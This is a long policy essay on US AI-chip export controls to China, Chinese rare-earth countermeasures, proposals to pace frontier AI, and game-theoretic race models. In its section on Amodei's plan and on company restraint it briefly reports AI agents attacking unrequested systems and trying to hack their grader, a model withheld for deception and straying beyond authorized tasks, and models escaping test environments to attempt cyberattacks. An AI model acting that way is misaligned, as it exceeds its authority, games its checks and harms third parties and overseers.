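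The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a TPP of about 32 million, so an operator would need a license to rent out a similar cluster. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several linked sites.

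A data center that already served Chinese customers above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products, because it does not see them as the same threat. It reviews license applications for other uses case by case, although it still presumes denial for most exports of the strongest chips to Chinese companies. Treating remote access less strictly makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a remote customer, while a chip in China is hard to recover.

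The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs a license for chips that an American company can install in Malaysia without one. The Commerce Department has also threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The five governments are not parties to the U.S. rivalry with China. They have a stronger complaint about unequal access than China does, because Washington does not accuse them of planning to misuse the chips themselves.

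The same rule formally removed the worldwide rule of January 2025. In less than two years, the United States had proposed requiring licenses to export chips to nearly every country, dropped the plan, and then brought licensing back for a shorter list of countries.

### Bottlenecks and ways around them

American controls can reach so far because a few companies dominate each stage of production. Nvidia and AMD design most of the best chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Japanese companies supply other essential tools and chemicals, and South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory.

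The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023, after American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced tools. This group of supplier countries is small and easy to organize compared with the nuclear suppliers. The United States also claims legal authority over foreign products made with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools needs American permission for some of its sales.

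Chinese buyers have found several ways around the controls, including buying before they take effect. BIS said in 2023 that it had not given companies six months' notice of the first rule because Chinese firms would have used the time to stockpile tools and parts.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. If even a small share of those chips did, their value would exceed that of the smuggling case prosecutors announced in December 2025.

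Renting computing power abroad was often legal. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, to train AI models in a local data center and take the results home. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's new statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, which suggests that the old rules were at least unclear.

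Chinese companies also design their own chips. Huawei obtained many of the parts for its Ascend chips from TSMC through an intermediary, despite American rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these parts. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can produce fairly advanced chips with older Dutch machines, but they cost more to make and it can make fewer of them.

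### Evidence of effect

Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. The second figure was based on testimony from the Commerce Department, where an official had estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

These numbers exaggerate the gap in the computing power that each side can use, because American-designed chips go to customers worldwide, including in China. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified by early 2025, and China had about 15%. This five-to-one ratio is a better guide to the computing power available to developers, though Epoch's data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing and Chinese owners have reasons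 to hide their machines.

The gap between the models is smaller still. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Chinese developers have used their limited chips efficiently. Chhabra also accuses them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than the original developer needed.

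A lag of a few months therefore does not show whether the controls worked. They may have had effects that a comparison of the best published models misses, because computing power also determines how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run. American companies also had more money and an earlier start, which could account for some or all of the lag. Chhabra asked where the competition would stand without the controls, which is the right question, but nobody has a good way to answer it.

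Statements from Chinese laboratories are the best evidence that the controls hurt, because a company has little reason to advertise its own weakness:

- Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.
- DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having used less computing power in training.
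- Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less.

Chinese leaders have made similar admissions. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke of shortcomings in "key core technologies" and urged officials to "face up to the gap".

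There is also good evidence that denial sped up Chinese substitution. Goswami predicts that the restrictions will push China toward self-reliance and permanently split the world technology market. China had already set up a national chip fund in 2014, but its AI companies still preferred Nvidia's chips. Demand changed after 2022, when the controls gave these companies and the government a reason to support domestic suppliers. In late 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, said the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

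China's production of AI chips has improved more slowly than demand has grown. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to reach that stage by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

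The controls have probably given the United States some years in which China is short of computing power, but they have probably also made the Chinese chip industry stronger in the long run. Reopening sales in 2025 and 2026 may have combined the disadvantages of denying chips and selling them. The earlier denials had already given China strong reasons to replace American chips, and the new licenses let it buy them while it developed replacements.

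### China's objections and its own controls

When the first controls appeared in October 2022, China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export rules to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". The language has changed little since. In June 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson demanded an end to "discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". The Commerce Ministry added that the United States had interfered in trade between China and other countries and departed from an understanding between the two presidents. It also threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*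 (2026).

This complaint is mainly about unequal access, but it is also about unequal possession, since the American armed forces use the same chips. Nuclear suppliers can remind non-nuclear members of the NPT that they promised to forgo nuclear weapons. American officials can't point to a similar promise from China, which has never agreed to forgo advanced AI, and the United States has not offered to limit its own in return. The United States bases its controls on its own judgment that Chinese military use would be dangerous. That judgment may be enough reason to refuse a sale, but it gives China no reason to regard the controls as a shared rule.

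The exceptions further weaken the American case, because critics can easily point out that the government describes a chip as a threat to national security and then takes a percentage of the sales.

China also denies technology to others. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, weapons and electronics, and refines more than 90% of them. It has restricted several materials in turn:

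| Date | Chinese control | What came before it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | American chip rule issued the previous day | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths | New American tariffs | In force |
| October 2025 | Licenses for five more, and for some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

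Judging by its timing, China's 2024 ban was the clearest retaliation for chip controls, while the licenses of April 2025 were mostly part of a dispute over tariffs. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported the latest suspension of the 2024 ban. A separate ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users remains in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

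China's October 2025 controls on rare earths closely copied American methods. They applied to goods made outside China, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) observes that the United States has long used this kind of control for chips. They also required case-by-case review of rare earths for making advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. American officials objected in terms that Chinese diplomats might have used about American controls. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the controls a "global supply-chain power grab", and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described the dispute as "China versus the world".

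Each government objects to long-arm controls while using them. The American reply is fair in that China can hardly call such controls wrong in principle, but it does not settle whether either country's controls are justified. China could claim that it acted in self-defense, but its October 2025 rules restricted buyers in many countries that had done nothing to it. The United States could also answer that AI chips are more dangerous than magnets.

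China's controls won concessions. After trade talks in late 2025, China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies for the same period (Federal Register, 2025). China had found a bottleneck of its own, and both governments treated part of their export controls as something to trade. This makes denial less reliable as a safety measure, because a restriction that a president imposes for security reasons may be traded away in the next round of talks.

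AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months on 9 November 2026. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. The meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

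## Plans to slow AI at home and withhold chips abroad

American chip controls restrict Chinese buyers but place no limits on American AI developers. In 2026, several leaders of those developers began to argue that American developers should slow down too. Their proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of the proposals call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing those models' improvement without halting it.

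### Who would have to slow down

A slowdown could apply to one company, to every company in a country, or to every country able to build frontier AI. Including more developers leaves fewer rivals free to race ahead but makes agreement harder. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) rates domestic regulation as more likely to work than an international agreement, but is fairly pessimistic about both.

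The best-known early proposal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 signatories. They included Elon Musk, who had set up his own AI company that month. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

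Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that idea "made little sense back then". He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. This is a reasonable point about research, but the 2023 letter also called for time for governments to write rules, and governments could have used that time.

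The institute's next letter, in October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. If the bill became law, the United States would give up far more than it did with plutonium reprocessing, because the country leads the world in AI and companies expect to make a lot of money from the technology.

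Employees of the frontier companies made a more cautious request in July 2026. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatories, and nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake, and adds that the signatories disagree about much else. The letter places no restrictions on anyone for now, which probably made it easier to sign.

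OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's wording, and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Its explanation for the lack of restraint applies to governments as well as companies. Each is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Nuclear suppliers were in a similar position when a competitor could take any sale they refused.

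Others wanted companies to act before governments did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate.

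### Amodei's plan

In January 2026 Amodei thought a slowdown was essentially impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, describes how Amodei's view had changed by 12 September, when he published the first of two essays on pacing.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that since roughly the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.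 He thought that even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce such risks.

The plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have the same kind of access to a company as its employees. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Like nuclear inspectors, they don't slow development themselves, but without them competitors could not tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

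Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. A more basic problem, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, is that the industry has not agreed on what to limit. Missile suppliers could specify a range and a payload, but a limit on AI could apply to a model's abilities, the computing power behind it, or the share of a company's resources that goes into new models.

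Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, "to the extent this is possible". But Amodei also wants to deny China the means to catch up. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei's essay also calls for action against smuggling, remote access to data centers abroad, and distillation of American models.

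Amodei wrote that these measures, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically. This is a version of the lead-time argument, which holds that a country can use a larger lead to go more slowly and safely. He had defended the combination before, telling ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic urged tighter controls so that democracies would have a commanding lead by 2028.

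The forecast of a wider lead is hard to check. Under the existing controls, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. But current policy lets Chinese companies buy some strong American chips. Amodei's measures would be stricter, so the past gap may understate the lead they could produce. They would also give China more reason to make its own chips. China's target for producing them with a domestic extreme ultraviolet machine is 2028, well within those three to five years.

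Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Three such waits would total six to nine months, roughly as long as the present American lead. That helps explain why the same essay calls for the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

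### What companies have given up

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." The record so far gives this prediction considerable support.

The clearest exception is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up sales by holding it back, but only until November, when it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

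The US government caused two other interruptions, so neither shows that a company will hold back by choice. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to the Commerce Department's license rule. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days in June when these two leading American models were unavailable worldwide. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, after officials decided that it had similar capabilities.

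Delaying a release also does less than slowing development, because the company still has the model and can use it to build the next one. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, note that in several recent incidents the models that escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks had not yet been released. Keeping such a model off the market keeps customers from misusing it, but leaves much of the danger that worries Amodei.

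Anthropic has also given up some revenue to deny its models to others. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities from China and other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone that far. The policy does not slow Anthropic's own research.

Most of the new commitments are voluntary. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic describes its first steps toward Amodei's legislative principles as voluntary too. Auditors and evaluators can tell the public more about what companies are doing, but a company could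 pass every audit and still develop its models as fast as before.

### Objections in the United States

Altman and Musk endorsed the September essay, and Axios later counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among its supporters. President Trump did not endorse it. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

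Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping the rules of their own industry to suit themselves. The worry is fair, because large developers can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than start-ups can. Anthropic's rivals support the plan, which counts against the idea that it mainly benefits Anthropic, but it could still benefit all the big companies.

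Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sacks, calling for stronger government enforcement. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company was still preparing to go public. Supervisors in banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who sit beside far better paid Anthropic staff, and might like to work there, would have good reason not to offend the company. Amodei's November proposal for legislation would partly meet this objection, but only if Congress acts.

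### Objections in China

In an editorial, the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who found the plan contradictory. Xiang said Amodei admits that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and would gain from such restrictions.

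Stan reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony. But according to the Global Times, the ministry made its statement a few days before the essay appeared, in response to American accusations about distillation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun did respond to the calls for a slowdown, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI.

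State media have an obvious reason to attack export controls, but Xiang's point deserves an answer. Governments can contain a rival and cooperate with it at the same time. The United States used CoCom to keep computers from the Soviet Union while the two countries were drafting the NPT together. But that treaty let both of them keep their arsenals, whereas Amodei's plan would ask China to slow down while it was behind and to accept controls meant to keep it there. The plan depends heavily on how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, a question that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises.

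The plan partly answers the complaint about unequal possession, because American companies would accept limits before anyone asked China to. Trump said the plan helps China because he objected to the slowdown at home, while the Global Times said it targets China because the newspaper objected mainly to withholding chips abroad. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

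### Restraint for members, denial for outsiders

Other proposals make denial depend on whether a country accepts restraint. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a deal that slows both countries down.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what DeepSeek's V3 needed. They would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities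 and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI models. Members would not supply AI chips to countries outside the coalition.

| Proposal | Who slows down | Who faces denial | What would end the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essays | American companies, then those in other democracies, and China if it agrees | China | Controls continue alongside coordination |
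| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | China, if it rejects a deal | Agreeing to slow down |
| MIRI draft | Every member | Countries outside the agreement | Joining it |

Like the nuclear bargain, the MIRI draft combines a promise of restraint with inspections, and limits trade with countries that have not accepted them. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same ban to every member, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

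Equal rules would remove much of the complaint about fairness, but the leading countries would have to give up more. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The limits on research would also be much harder to verify than the limits on chips, since a few people with ordinary computers can work on better training methods. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) likewise wants humanity to "close the gates" to superintelligence and build more limited AI tools instead.

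### American and Chinese steps since September 2026

The two governments have begun with much smaller commitments. Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats when they met in New York before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements; the main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November.

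An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because one could mistake a rogue swarm of AI agents for a deliberate attack by the other. Like the launch notices under the Hague Code, the channel requires neither side to give up anything it wants to build. Amodei welcomed such a channel in a footnote to the November essay.

The day after Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is a form of shared self-restraint, though "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to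 looking briefly at a screen.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into how to define it. Any treaty banning superintelligence would need a definition.

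## Whether denying a rival makes it safer to slow down

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has agreed to slow down. American opponents of a slowdown say that China would catch up. The lead-time argument answers them in three steps:

1. Denying China chips, and the tools to make them, widens the American lead.
2. A wider lead makes caution cheaper, because American developers can slow down and still be ahead.
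3. American developers then spend part of the lead on safety.

In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making its own systems safe. He thought it could stay ahead either by going faster or by holding its rival back. Going faster leaves less time to be careful, so he wanted to rely on export controls as far as possible, though he added that the plan "may be futile".

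The first two steps are claims about cause and effect that evidence could confirm or refute. The last is a decision somebody has to make. A country with a two-year lead can spend six months of it on safety or keep all of it.

A country with a lead has strong reasons to keep it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's main policy paper on competition with China, argues that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It presents the lead partly as a way to avoid a reckless race, but also as a way for democracies to write the rules for AI, stay ahead militarily and supply the rest of the world. Slowing down would put each of those other aims at some risk. The paper also describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line. If that is right, there will never be an obvious moment when it is safe to use the lead to slow down.

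In Amodei's example, a quarter of the lead goes to extra safety work. At that rate, the present lead of about seven months would allow less than two months of such work, and a 24-month lead would allow six. In September 2026, however, Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two. One year would use up half of even the largest lead that Anthropic thinks possible, and two years all of it. Denial could therefore allow the slowdown Amodei wants only if the United States were willing to give up most of what it had gained.

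### A model of the race

Losing access to chips may also make a country more determined to win. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple mathematical model to show why this matters.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

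A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1. If another team wins safely, each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level follows a short rule:

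Leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The gap is the distance between the top two teams. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so the rule gives a safety level of 0.5. If the second team accepts defeat, it has a 50% chance of a disaster and a 50% chance of a safe rival victory worth 0.6, for an average of 0.3. To win, it would have to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning at that safety level would be worth just under 0.3 on average, so the team gains nothing by trying.

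If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, accepting defeat would be worth 0.36 to the second team. But that team could now win with a safety level of almost 0.4, so it would cut corners and overtake. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety low enough that the second team would rather accept defeat.

Now suppose that the leader denies its rival chips and the gap grows to 0.3.

| | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
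|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Denial, enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Denial, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Denial halves the danger if enmity stays the same, but raises the danger above its original level if enmity doubles. The break-even point is an enmity of 0.6. Denial helps only if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on this scale, so it is unknown which row of the table describes chip controls.

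Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above depends only on the second team's. American goodwill would therefore make the race safer only if it changed how much China minded losing, and China is the country the controls are most likely to anger.

The number of competitors also affects the risk. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.4, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of about 35% for two teams and 60% for five, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability. This is a problem for the lead-time argument, since the closest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company, and keeping chips from China does not widen the gap between them. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all the American companies. That is true, but Congress has not passed one.

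The model also assumes the last step of the lead-time argument. Its teams want only to win and to avoid a disaster, so a leader that is far enough ahead to be careful always is. A real company might use its lead to earn more money instead, or might not believe that the danger is serious.

### Laggards who gamble

The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors have since built models that unfold over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker, safer version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build.

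A state tends to wait to deploy if it is so far behind that cutting corners would give it little chance of winning, or if it does not much mind losing. But a state that is behind, badly wants to avoid losing and has technology good enough to give it a chance will gamble on deploying early. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Under those conditions, an even race is safer than one with a clear leader, since a state that has caught up can get the same performance at less risk.

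This weakens the case for controls that only partly work. China's AI companies are highly capable and months behind, so they are much more like the frustrated competitor than the hopeless one. Very strict controls might eventually make China give up on the race, but the race could become more dangerous before that happened. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to decide which country to help or hinder. In their model, higher enmity never makes the race safer, and they suggest that reducing it may be the better policy.

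Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generally find that a race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. They also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. *Racing to the Precipice* is less favorable to openness, especially when enmity is highest.

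Export controls can make a rival's capability harder to judge, because a company that smuggles chips has to hide them. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. American officials who cannot count China's chips might make that mistake. Controls could then widen the actual American lead without making the United States feel any safer.

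### Sharing as an alternative

A leader could also offer its rival something in return for restraint, most obviously safety knowledge. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's methods for making models more reliable, and he saw no conflict between sharing those methods and withholding chips.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example in which a small gift of safety research could do harm. Enmity is fairly low, and the trailing state stays out as long as deploying the most powerful version available carries more than about a 17% risk of disaster. Below that level, both states deploy at full strength, so a safety improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall. States with higher enmity are more willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway, so sharing safety research is, perhaps surprisingly, more likely to help between bitter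 rivals.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a larger trade, modeled on the NPT's exchange of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build bombs. The trailing state would stop working toward the most powerful AI. Whenever the leader made a discovery, it would give the trailing state an older one, so the gap between them would stay the same. If either side broke the deal, both would go back to racing.

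Paying the trailing state in cash would not work as well as sharing technology with it. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the trailing state would expect this. Shared technology keeps the trailing state strong enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

When the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable, such a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In the paper's main example, the two sides make a deal when the gap is two discoveries. At one discovery, the trailing state thinks it can win and prefers to race. At three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to want a deal.

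Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage. That makes sense if the obstacle is China's hope of winning. But in Stafford and Trager's model, a large enough advantage could remove America's own interest in a deal. The model also allows for a worse case, in which ordinary AI advances are so profitable that no gap of any size will stop the race. That could well be the current situation, given how much companies expect to earn from AI.

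### The strongest case for denial

A close race leaves little room for caution. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the widely read 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, warns that a tight race through the most dangerous period could lead each side to abandon caution for fear that the other might get ahead. It concludes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". Anthropic adds that governments become reluctant to regulate when they fear falling behind. Amodei had seen this with American safety bills, whose opponents argued that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down, an argument he called "absolutely correct".

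Fear of the technology may not be enough to slow a close race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the ordinary theory of investment, in which waiting is more worthwhile when a mistake would do more damage. It finds that when the winner gains a large enough advantage, fear of coming second cancels out this reason to wait, and competitors deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. If so, Amodei was too hopeful when he suggested in 2025 that really convincing evidence of danger might bring the two countries together, because coming second would also have to become less frightening or less likely.

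Chips are a practical target for controls because governments can license them more easily than talent or ideas, which also matter. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The same bottleneck could help enforce an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that keeping export controls preserves the option of using the chip supply for other purposes, such as cutting off countries that let companies develop AI unsafely. A government that broke a promise to slow down would need many advanced chips to benefit from doing so. If the other parties controlled the supply, they could refuse to sell that government more.

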